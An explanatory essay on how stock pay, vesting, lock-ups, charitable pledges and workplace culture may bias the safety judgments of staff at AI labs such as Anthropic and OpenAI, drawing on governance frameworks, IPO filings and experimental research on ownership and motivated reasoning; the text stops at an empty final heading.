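# Stock pay, company culture and the independence of safety staff at AI labs

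## What does it mean for a lab safety researcher's judgment to be conflicted?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI systems employ people to find out how dangerous those systems are. These safety staff test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They also look for signs that it deceives its users, build safeguards, and write up their findings for the executives who decide whether to train, use or sell it. Most of them own a stake in the company, and they answer to its managers and work with people who believe in what it is doing. Critics ask whether anyone in that position will say that a model is too dangerous when saying so would badly hurt the company.

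The job varies with rank. Most safety staff are evaluators, who design and run tests, or researchers working on safeguards. At the senior end, OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness to lead its tracking of capabilities that could create severe new risks (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). Team names don't reliably show who does this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

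### Where an objection can come

A critical moment is a decision where a safety objection would cost the company a lot, such as one about a release, a risk report or a pause in training. The labs' own rules show the part safety staff play in such decisions.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the dangers of the company's models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it, decide whether the assessment is adequate, and decide how to proceed with development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects part of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that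 rivals' models pose the risk anyway.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works similarly. Test results go to a Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Company leadership appoints the group's members and chair. OpenAI has been rewriting this framework since August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the details may change.

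On paper, safety staff at both companies mostly advise, and the chief executive has the final say below the board. Anthropic's scaling officer is the exception, because that officer shares the approval. The others decide which tests to run, how to interpret them and how to word the results. Any distortion in that work can mislead the people who make the decision, because they learn about the danger largely from the report.

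Conflicts of judgment can also arise outside release decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Whoever writes that documentation would have to do it while expensive computers sit idle.

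If advice fails, a worried employee can ask for a pause, file an internal complaint, go to the board, go to a regulator, speak in public or resign. The later steps are harder to take back.

### A conflict is not yet a bias

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for doctors and medical researchers in 2009, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment about a primary one. For a safety researcher, the primary interest is finding dangers and reporting them accurately. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and the wish to do colleagues a favour. None of these is shameful, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

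On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it has influenced anybody. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company has a conflict even if her ruling is correct. Bias is the distortion of judgment that a conflict may or may not produce. So an employee who says their stock has never changed their findings is denying bias, but still has a conflict. They may also be wrong about the bias, since the National Academies cite research suggesting that people can be influenced without noticing.

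A better reply to concerns about conflicts of interest is that people should judge the work rather than the researcher. The National Academies answer that many people affected by a professional decision cannot assess it, and that those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. This answer applies fairly well to AI labs, because few outsiders can examine a model before its release. It is weaker where outside evaluators get the same access as the staff.

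Secondary interests can also weigh against release. Someone who has built a career on warning about AI gains recognition from a dramatic finding, and a team that keeps finding dangers has a claim to a larger budget. At a critical moment, though, nearly all the financial incentives favour release.

The labs already treat financial ties as a problem for people other than their own safety researchers. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company or being a relative, partner or housemate of anyone who works there. The policy's drafting procedure sets no such condition for the employees who write the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for the outside assessors the company now hosts, including conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. OpenAI's own evaluators usually hold stock in the company.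 According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the directors who receive their findings may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all in safety and security decisions.

A conflict of interest is often confused with a conflict of obligation, in which two real duties compete and no private interest is involved. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A researcher who accepts this argument can favour a risky release for the sake of safety. The argument may be right, but acting on it also protects the value of the researcher's stock, and it is very hard for outsiders, and perhaps for the researcher, to tell which consideration led to that position.

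### Three ways to fail

Ruth, an invented evaluator, tests whether new models could help people make biological weapons. Her lab requires extra safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training. A week before a launch, the new model scores below the warning threshold on the standard test. Ruth then gives it better tools and more attempts, and it scores above the threshold in three runs out of ten. She suspects, but isn't sure, that an overly generous grading script explains two of those three results. A trial with human volunteers would tell her much more but take six weeks.

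Ruth might fail to see the danger and sincerely conclude that the three runs are noise. Interpreting the same runs differently if they had come from a competitor's model would be the sign of bias.

A safety researcher might see that some test runs scored high enough to raise concern, and soften her report. She thinks the results are probably real, but writes that "isolated results exceeded the indicative score, possibly owing to grading error". She could defend every word, but an executive reading the report in a hurry will approve the launch.

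Or Ruth might see the danger and stay silent. She might leave the extra runs out of the discussion, or report them plainly but take the matter no further when her managers launch anyway. Dropping the matter isn't always a failure, since somebody has to decide and Ruth may be wrong. But it is a failure if she still believes the danger is severe and keeps quiet to protect herself.

The right remedy depends on whether an evaluator fails to see a danger or sees it and is afraid to report it. A confidential hotline may help an evaluator who is afraid to speak, but it does nothing for one who sincerely sees no problem. Having a second evaluator rerun the tests might catch a danger the first one missed, but it would not help much if both kept quiet.

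### How stock pay works

Equity is ownership in the company given as pay. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a price fixed when the company granted the option. If that price is $10 and the shares now trade at $50, using the option gains the holder $40. If the shares then fall 40%, to $30, the gain halves to $20, and at $10 or below there is nothing to gain. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, delivered once conditions such as a period of service are met. Private companies often add a second condition, such as a stock market listing. The same 40% fall in the share price reduces the unit's value by 40% rather than by half.

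Employees earn the grant by staying at the company, on a schedule called vesting. Vesting commonly takes four years, with nothing in the first twelve months and regular instalments after that. People who leave normally lose whatever has not vested. If they hold vested options, they may have only a few months after leaving to buy the shares at the fixed price.

While a company is private, employees who want to sell their shares mostly depend on tender offers, organised sales in which investors or the company itself buy shares at a set price, often with a cap on how much each person may sell. After a listing, insiders may not sell during a lock-up period, which commonly lasts about six months. An employee waiting for a tender offer or the end of a lock-up has wealth on paper that bad news could reduce before they can sell.

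Ruth could therefore lose money in two ways. If her objection hurts the company, all her equity, vested or not, loses value. One delayed launch may barely lower the share price, while a long pause in training could lower it a lot. If she loses her job over the objection, she forfeits her unvested equity regardless of the share price.

### Five channels of influence

Stock is the most obvious channel and could cause all three failures. It gives Ruth a reason to want the runs to be noise, which can lead her to weigh the evidence towards that conclusion without noticing (motivated reasoning). If she does see the danger, the stock gives her a reason to describe it gently and a further reason not to resign over it.

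Belonging mainly affects the report and what follows it. Ruth eats lunch with the engineers who have worked weekends for this launch. Nobody threatens her, but she doesn't want to be the colleague who wrecks the launch over two doubtful runs. The official guidance also makes restraint look professional. OpenAI asks its advisory group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. That instruction is sensible, but it also gives someone who wants to soften a paragraph a reason to do so.

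Cognitive capture happens when people who are meant to check an organisation gradually adopt its outlook, without being bribed or ordered to. Typically, the result is that a danger goes unnoticed. After three years, Ruth has seen several alarming test results come to nothing and has come to believe that delay hands the lead to less careful rivals. She interprets the three runs in light of that experience, and would still do so if she sold her shares. Some of what she has absorbed may be real learning, which makes capture hard to identify.

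Selection can affect the team's judgment without changing Ruth's. Suppose the most worried member of her team left last spring, and the lab filled the post with someone who finds its plans reassuring. Each person's judgment is as honest as before, but the team is less worried on average. The colleague who would have insisted on the six-week trial is gone, and the team misses the danger. Selection can also lead to silence if the people who stay are more willing to live with decisions they dislike.

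Exit agreements restrict what Ruth can say after she leaves. A confidentiality agreement forbids her to reveal private information, such as the test results, but does not by itself forbid criticism. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company, even truthfully. Anthropic now commits not to use such terms to block safety concerns. These agreements limit her speech without impairing her judgment, though an employee who expects to sign one may give up on objecting publicly well before leaving. If a company can make her equity depend on signing, the stock gives her a financial reason to sign.

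Only stock and belonging are conflicts of interest in the strict sense, since capture changes beliefs, selection changes who is in a group, and exit agreements restrict speech. Conflict-of-interest rules still focus on money. The National Academies' practical reason is that financial interests are not necessarily more corrupting than others, but are easier to measure and so easier to regulate fairly. For example, a lab can count Ruth's shares more easily than it can measure her friendships.

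### Why ambiguous evidence matters

A slight wish for good news matters mainly when the test results are unclear. Suppose Ruth starts with a 20% belief that the model is over the threshold, odds of one to four, and will raise the alarm above 25%. If she takes the three runs at face value, as twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the odds become one to two, or 33%, and she raises the alarm. If her wish for good news leads her to treat the runs as uninformative, she stays at 20% and does not. Now suppose the evidence is fifty times as likely from a dangerous model, which would raise her belief to 93%. Even if the same wish leads her to treat it as only twenty-five times as likely, her belief reaches 86% and she still raises the alarm.

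Evidence on AI risk is usually closer to the doubtful case. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. The tests in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measure proxies for danger. A high score does not prove that a model has reached a threshold, and a low score is only a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools or prompting may later draw out more. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Such judgments can change quickly. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI first thought its model Astra might reach the critical level for cyberattacks, and in September 2026, after more tests, concluded that it did.

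A company can reduce the room for bias by deciding in advance how it will treat uncertain results. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. Under that practice, Ruth's three runs would count against the launch unless she could explain them away. She would still have to judge, a week before the launch, whether a suspected fault in the grading script was enough to explain them.

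## How much money can a safety employee lose by objecting?

The amount Ruth could lose by objecting depends on how many shares she holds, how many have vested, and whether she can sell any before the bad news gets out. Labs rarely disclose individual stock grants, so most of the public data covers whole companies.

### What the labs pay

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Figures for safety roles are scarcer. OpenAI advertised a head of preparedness job at $555,000 a year plus equity, but did not disclose the amount of equity, which may well have been worth more than the salary.

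In December 2025 OpenAI dropped the usual wait before a recruit's first shares vest, as xAI had done earlier that year. According to the Journal, OpenAI wanted new employees to be able to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested.

Google DeepMind staff receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet, and Meta staff receive Meta shares. Both companies are publicly traded, so staff can usually sell their shares soon after they vest. Alphabet and Meta publish the cost of stock pay for the whole company but not for AI safety teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but such offers to a few sought-after researchers are a poor guide to what an evaluator earns.

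### Anthropic's $232.5 billion

The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish them when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes its counts from the final prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors. It reports about 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units outstanding. At the listing price of $83 a share, the options cover shares worth about $147 billion and the units about $85 billion.

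Option holders would have to pay an average of $2.91 a share to use their options, or about $5.2 billion in total, and would also owe tax. Because that price is so low, the average option now rises and falls in value almost as a share does. If the share price fell 10% from $83, the gain on the average option would fall 10.4%. Recent recruits may hold options with higher fixed prices, which would lose proportionally more.

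None of the restricted stock units had met its service condition by November 19, the first day of trading, so their holders would normally lose all $85 billion by leaving. Unvested options would add to that loss, but the published counts combine them with vested ones.

Dividing the $232.5 billion by Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees gives an average of $43.9 million. EconoTimes warns that this average does not describe any individual's holdings, because the prospectus gives only totals. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and its earliest recruits received their options when the shares were worth very little. If, for illustration, 300 early employees held half the pool and the other 5,000 shared the rest, the early employees would have about $387 million each and the others about $23 million.

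Former employees may also hold some of the options, although the headcount covers only current staff. The pool also leaves out shares that employees already own outright. So the average can't be used to estimate what a typical safety researcher at Anthropic stands to lose, though it does make holdings in the millions of dollars plausible for many of them.

### When employees can sell

An employee who has sold their shares no longer has to worry about the price, but chances to sell have been limited. OpenAI capped how much each person could sell in its October 2025 tender offer, so anyone who held more than the cap stayed exposed to the share price.

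Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a similar sale at Anthropic that February. *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) put its likely size at $5 billion to $6 billion and said former employees could also take part. Nine months later the listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, more than four times the $350 billion valuation used in the sale. The share price rose by less because the company had issued new shares in the meantime. Even so, anyone who sold in February to become more independent gave up a great deal of money.

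The listing brought a lock-up that restricts most holders for up to 180 days from the November 18 prospectus, or until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results (Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The seven cofounders face restrictions for up to 365 days.

Anthropic's directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An earlier version of the filing had capped those sales at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Further batches, which also include other investors' shares, can be sold from December 15, January 5, January 19 and February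 2, and a larger batch after the annual results. Even so, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring (Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

At least one of Anthropic's regular Risk Reports will probably come due while much of the staff's wealth is still locked up. The end of the lock-up won't fully solve the problem for safety staff, because US law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public lacks. An evaluator who has just found a serious danger in an unreleased model may therefore have to hold her shares until the finding is public.

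### What the shares let employees vote on

Owning shares could in principle give safety staff some power over the company as well as a reason to worry about its share price, but at Anthropic it gives them little power. The company sold Class A shares to the public, and each carries one vote. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven cofounders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. According to the filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. Ordinary shares could decide the result only if most of the cofounders cannot agree how to use their share, in which case its votes follow the split among the Class A votes.

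Employees other than the cofounders also receive Class E shares. These carry no right to any of the company's money, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) limits their votes to "certain limited matters". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

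That power could matter a great deal in a dispute over who runs the company, but it would not help Ruth stop a launch next week, since stockholders do not vote on releases. It also gives people with a lot of money at stake some control over the trust, while Anthropic intends the trustees themselves to be financially disinterested.

### A worked example

Every number in this example except the share price is invented. Suppose Ruth holds 50,000 vested and 50,000 unvested shares worth $83 each, for a total of $8.3 million. She is deciding whether to object formally to the launch.

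If her objection succeeds and the share price falls 10%, she loses $830,000. If she quits or is fired over the dispute, she forfeits the unvested half, worth $4.15 million. Suppose there is a 5% chance of the price fall and a 10% chance that she leaves. Multiplying each loss by its chance gives an expected loss of $41,500 from the share price and $415,000 from leaving, which is ten times as much.

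The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Assumptions | Expected loss from the share price | Expected loss from leaving |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original example | $41,500 | $415,000 |
| 1% chance of leaving | $41,500 | $41,500 |
| 20% chance of a 30% price fall | $498,000 | $415,000 |
| 90,000 shares vested, 10,000 unvested | $41,500 | $83,000 |
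| No shares vested | $41,500 | $830,000 |

In the original example, the expected loss from leaving exceeds the expected loss from a fall in the share price once the chance of leaving is above 1%. The expected loss from leaving is the chance of leaving times the value of the unvested shares. The expected loss from a price fall is the chance of the fall, times its size, times the value of all the shares. A long-serving employee with few unvested shares has less to lose from dismissal, but even in the fourth row of the table, dismissal remains the larger expected loss.

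The price concern is the larger one only when an objection could seriously damage the company, as a long pause in training might. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that safeguards against model theft had delayed its most advanced training by more than a month, and the shares still opened 34% above the listing price, as other EconoTimes reports noted. Nobody knows where they would have opened without the delay, but it clearly did not deter investors.

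Ordinary trading can also cost an employee as much as a successful objection. Canelakes records that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $88.91 on their second. Someone with Ruth's 100,000 shares would have lost $826,000 on paper in one day, almost exactly what Ruth would lose by winning her argument. An employee used to swings of that size might not give much thought to a 5% chance of another such loss.

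At Google DeepMind, losing the job should matter even more compared with a fall in the share price. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so delaying one model would probably move its share price less than the same delay would move Anthropic's. But losing unvested Alphabet shares would hurt just as much as losing unvested shares of equal value in a smaller company.

Ruth's objection can hurt the share price only if it has some effect, usually because the company delays the launch or the public learns of the danger, but she can lose her job even if managers ignore the objection. An employee who expects to be overruled therefore has almost no reason to worry about the share price but still has good reason to worry about losing the job.

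Leaving might cost Ruth less than $4.15 million, because a rival lab could offer her new equity to replace what she forfeits, and she would have owed tax on the forfeited shares. If a new employer replaced half, her expected loss would fall from $415,000 to $207,500, which is still five times the expected loss from the share price. But an evaluator with a reputation for stopping launches might not get such an offer. Under the exit terms that OpenAI used until 2024, which also put vested equity at risk, she could have lost all her shares, and her expected loss from leaving would have been $830,000.

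A lab can retaliate without firing anyone. Labs commonly give further stock grants to employees they want to keep, and a manager who finds Ruth difficult can recommend a smaller one. If an objection carried a 40% chance of costing her $500,000 in future grants, the expected loss would be $200,000. This kind of penalty would be hard for her to prove, because she would keep everything she already owned.

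### Could objecting protect the shares?

Stock also gives an employee a reason to prevent disasters. A dangerous model that causes a major accident could hurt the company far more than a delay would, so a shareholder might want Ruth to speak up.

The size of this effect depends on how likely the accident is. Suppose a successful objection lowers the share price by 10% and prevents an accident that would halve it. The objection then leaves Ruth better off financially only if the chance of the accident was above 20%, because a 20% chance of losing half the shares' value is an expected loss of 10%. Almost anyone who thought about the possible victims would want the launch stopped at a far lower risk.

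A lab's share price reflects only harm to the company. If its model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the damage would fall on people who own no shares in the lab. Equity therefore gives safety staff a sound financial reason to care about accidents that would embarrass or bankrupt the company, but a much weaker one to care about harm to everyone else.

Ruth's colleagues hold shares too. A 10% fall in the share price from $83 would cut the value of Anthropic's pool of options and units by about $23 billion. If Ruth worked there, her colleagues would bear most of that loss and would know that her objection had caused it.

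### Giving the stock away

Some employees have promised part of their equity to charity. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. Anthropic's early job advertisements offered the higher match on up to half of a person's grant, while later ones offered the lower match on up to a quarter.

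The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. That match of about $2.30 for every dollar pledged implies that around two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher match, so most of the money comes from people who joined early.

An employee who gives away shares no longer profits from them. Suppose Ruth pledges 25,000 of her vested shares to a charity. At $83 each, they are worth $2.08 million. Once she has given them away, she no longer bears the $207,500 loss that a 10% fall in the price would cause.

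But the charity now has a stake in the share price, and the match makes it larger than Ruth's was. With three shares added for each of hers, the charity receives 100,000 shares worth $8.3 million. The same 10% fall would cost it $830,000, or $415,000 if the match were one-to-one. If Ruth cares about malaria as much as her pledge suggests, she now has a stronger reason than before to want a high share price, although that reason is no longer selfish.

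That reason is still a secondary interest under the National Academies' definition, because it has nothing to do with whether the model is dangerous. An evaluator who catches herself hoping for a clean test result for the sake of her own fortune has an obvious reason to distrust that hope, but she may feel no such unease if she is thinking of children with malaria.

The pledge does not protect her from the cost of leaving, either. She cannot donate shares that never vest, and the company would presumably have nothing to match. If she planned to give away half of her unvested stock, she could therefore see resigning as taking money from the people she meant to help.

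The effect of a pledge depends largely on the cause it supports. A donor who funds independent research on AI risk may want both a high share price and a careful lab. She could reasonably conclude that one reckless launch would undo more good than her donation could pay for. People who give away millions of dollars have also shown that they care about more than getting rich.

Even an employee who has pledged no shares has a charitable reason to hope for a higher share price if they want the company's own giving to reach good causes. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. Canelakes, citing TechCrunch, puts the next such point at about $124.50 a share. An addition at that price would be worth roughly $42 billion.

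### How firm the pledges are

A pledge removes a private interest only if the donor cannot revoke it. Some donors move their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts in which the giver can recommend where the money goes but cannot reclaim it. Many of the pledged shares are still under lock-up, and the terms of the plan determine how firmly a pledge binds an employee before the transfer.

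The cofounders' promises are weaker. All seven have said they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the listing price. But the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to the filing, and have no legal force. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients, and they still own the shares until they transfer them.

Each Anthropic cofounder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth nearly $20 billion at $83 a share. A founder who kept the promise in full would still have a fifth of that, about $4 billion, and would lose some $400 million if the share price fell 10%. Dario Amodei is one of the seven cofounders, and as chief executive he must approve the Risk Reports that people like Ruth help to write.

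## Does owning stock change what people believe and report?

Ruth's stock gives her a reason to hope that her three worrying test runs are noise. A lab could test whether such a hope changes how evaluators read the evidence by giving stock to half of them by lottery, paying the rest the same value in cash, and showing everyone the same ambiguous results. The lottery would matter because employees who hold a lot of stock often joined early and may have believed in the company before they owned any of it.

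No published study appears to have tested this at an AI lab, or even compared the safety judgments of employees with larger and smaller holdings. The nearest evidence comes from studies of voters, online traders, students, auditors and the staff of other companies.

### Assets by lottery

In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Shayo randomly assigned Israeli and Palestinian financial assets to likely voters before Israel's 2015 election and gave them incentives to trade for up to seven weeks. They sent the voters no political messages. Voters who received assets shifted their votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process and became less opposed to concessions, although they had no direct financial reason to vote that way.

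The assets were assigned at random, so the result can't be explained by investors having different politics to begin with. It is good evidence that exposure to financial markets can change people's views. But the voters both owned assets and had a reason to follow the market, so the change may have come from paying attention to economic news rather than from owning the assets. They may also have learned something true about what conflict costs, so their changed votes don't necessarily show bias.

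*The Formation of Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2007) studied a more lasting kind of ownership, legal title to land. Some squatters on the outskirts of Buenos Aires received titles and others did not, for reasons unrelated to their characteristics. Those who received titles reported beliefs more favourable to a free market. But a title changes a family's life in many ways, and the new owners may have drawn their conclusions from that experience rather than from a wish to defend their property.

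Both studies concern people's broad outlook. They are more relevant to whether stock could make Ruth more inclined to believe that her lab should stay ahead of its rivals than to how she would interpret three test runs.

### Good news and bad news

In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021) found that owners overreact to bad news as well as to good, which general optimism about what they own would not explain.

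Participants recruited on an online work platform had to spend all their points on three of six assets that looked identical. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising in any round, which participants could estimate only by watching its price. After each of 15 rounds, they estimated that chance for all six assets, and they could earn a dollar for accuracy.

The 2019 draft by Hartzmark and colleagues gives its main results for 410 people, excluding those who seemed not to understand the task. When an asset had gained more than 20%, people rated its chance of rising 5.2 percentage points higher if they owned it than if they did not. When it had lost money, they rated the chance 1.9 points lower if they owned it. Their estimates for assets they had not bought were close to the correctly calculated values, so the error was in how they judged the assets they owned. The results were similar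 when the researchers assigned the assets instead of letting people choose.

Attention seems to explain much of this. In another version, the researchers asked people only about the assets they had not bought. Those estimates showed much the same overreaction, presumably because people were watching those prices more closely.

An evaluator who owns stock might therefore take one frightening result too seriously. But recent news about the value of AI companies has mostly been good. Anthropic's valuation, for example, more than quadrupled in the nine months before its listing. Someone who gives recent news too much weight would become overconfident about the company during such a period, and might become too pessimistic after a serious accident. The experiment did not test whether overconfidence about a company's prospects would extend to the safety of its models.

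The experiment also gave participants little to interpret. A price either rose or fell, whereas Ruth has to decide whether a fall is a grading error. The results count against the idea that ownership always makes people optimistic, but they are little help in predicting how owners handle evidence they can explain away.

### Bets inside Google

Google once let all its employees bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. They bet with play money, which the company converted into raffle tickets for prizes totaling $10,000 a quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the betting prices with what happened in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013 draft, published in 2015).

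Employees paid too much for bets on outcomes that were good for Google. This optimism was concentrated in bets on whether projects would finish on schedule, and was not statistically significant in bets on product quality or demand. People who worked on a project, and their friends, bet more optimistically on it. New recruits were also more optimistic than other staff. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found almost no bias at a basic materials company, called Firm X in the published paper, where the bets were on outside events such as commodity prices.

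These bets don't cleanly separate what people believed from what they wanted others to hear. Google displayed the prices on its internal home page, so a team could try to impress management by betting that it would meet its own deadline. But when Google's stock rose 2%, bets on good outcomes traded 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, and the link disappeared within two days. A wish to impress managers seems unlikely to come and go that quickly. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that strategy, overconfidence, mood and inexperience all contributed.

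If stock pay caused the swings, employees with more stock should have reacted more strongly. Cowgill and Zitzewitz tested this in *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, using Google's records from 2004 to 2008. In a staff survey, job satisfaction followed the share price more closely among employees with larger grants. Those employees did not react more strongly to the stock market as a whole, which suggests that their own holdings mattered.

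Google did not hand out grants at random, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that they cannot rule out other differences between the groups. The company might have given more stock to people whose moods swing more anyway, although personality tests showed no sign of this. The effect was also far too small for anyone to notice in a colleague. For an employee with an average grant, a typical good day for the stock raised satisfaction by a hundredth of a standard deviation.

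In the same records, Google employees judged job candidates and new ideas more harshly on days when the stock rose. A typical good day cut an engineering candidate's chance of passing a round of interviews by about 0.8 percentage points. The effect was small, but it counts against the idea that a rising share price would make safety evaluators more lenient.

### Taking a side

Owning stock can give people an interest in a particular answer, and so can being assigned to a side. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same file and guessed what a real judge had awarded. Plaintiffs guessed higher than defendants, even though both were offered a bonus for coming close.

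In a second version, students learned which side they were on only after reading the file. The gap between the guesses shrank by more than half, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%. Much of the bias therefore seems to enter while people take in the evidence. Ruth knows whose model she is testing and what she owns before she sees the first result.

Conflicts of interest can bias professionals too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases that the accounting rules did not settle. They told half that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. Age and years of experience made no difference, although the auditors were young,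 with an average age of 29.

The cases were hypothetical, and no auditor stood to lose a client. The consent form also told the auditors that the study was about auditor independence and bias, which gave them reason to be on guard. When the researchers asked what the correct figures would be, the first group's answers also favoured the company, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman then tested whether people believe their own biased reports. They put 112 volunteers into groups of four to negotiate the sale of an invented company. Two members of each group were the buyer and the seller, and the other two advised them. Afterward, each adviser estimated the company's value in a report that only the experimenter would see. Advisers earned an extra $3 if this estimate came within $3 million of the $14 million at which a panel of experts had valued the company.

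Sellers' advisers privately estimated the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers estimated it at $9.8 million. Nobody gained by slanting these estimates, so the advisers had probably come to believe something close to what their side wanted to be true.

The researchers also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could receive further business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates, but the test was too weak to show that pay has little further effect once a person has taken a side. With 56 advisers spread over two roles and three kinds of pay, each combination had only about nine people. For advisers whose pay depended on the price, a $1 million change in the sale price changed their pay by only 50 cents.

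Pay did affect what the advisers told their clients. Those who hoped for future business endorsed the client's valuation outright 17% of the time, compared with about half the time under the other kinds of pay. Two-thirds of the changes they suggested moved the valuation further in the client's favour, so their lower endorsement rate doesn't show that they were more independent.

In a third experiment, every adviser received the same flat fee, but the two sides' private estimates still differed by about $5 million. An evaluator with no stock could therefore still lean towards her employer's view.

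### "I never notice it"

Some lab employees reply that they have argued for costly safety measures and never noticed their equity influencing them. They may be describing their experience honestly, but people are poor judges of their own bias.

The advisers in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments knew that they were biased but greatly underestimated by how much. Asked to rate their bias from 0 to 10, advisers in the second experiment gave an average answer of 4.6. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their private estimates by an average of $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

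The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross named it in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), and found that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) offers a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

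The same blindness may affect how people judge conflict-of-interest rules. Loewenstein heard staff object to a hospital's new policy and wondered whether their objections would sound ridiculous if they seemed to concern another profession. Carnegie Mellon University reports that he and his colleagues later found motivated bias among doctors and financial planners. A lab employee could similarly ask whether they would accept "I never notice it" from an auditor who owned shares in a client.

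If Ruth says she never notices her stock affecting her judgment, that is very weak evidence that it doesn't, because an affected person would probably say the same. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the stock affects her judgment. Suppose also that 95% of unaffected people and 80% of affected people would say they never notice an effect. After hearing Ruth say it, the outsider should lower the estimate to about 46%.

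Critics can take this argument too far by treating an admission of bias as proof of it and a denial as proof of a blind spot, so that nothing Ruth says could count in her favour. Research on the blind spot shows that introspection is unreliable, but it doesn't show that any particular person is biased. Her actions are better evidence. A record of recommending expensive delays should count somewhat in her favour, though nobody can know how many more she would have recommended without the stock.

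Some employees accept that they are biased but think that friendships, status and the fear of being wrong affect them much more than equity does. The experiments with advisers make that plausible, since taking a side was enough to shift the advisers' estimates. But those experiments compared the effect of a role with the effect of a few dollars, so they don't show whether the role would still matter more than several million.

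### Stock options and silence

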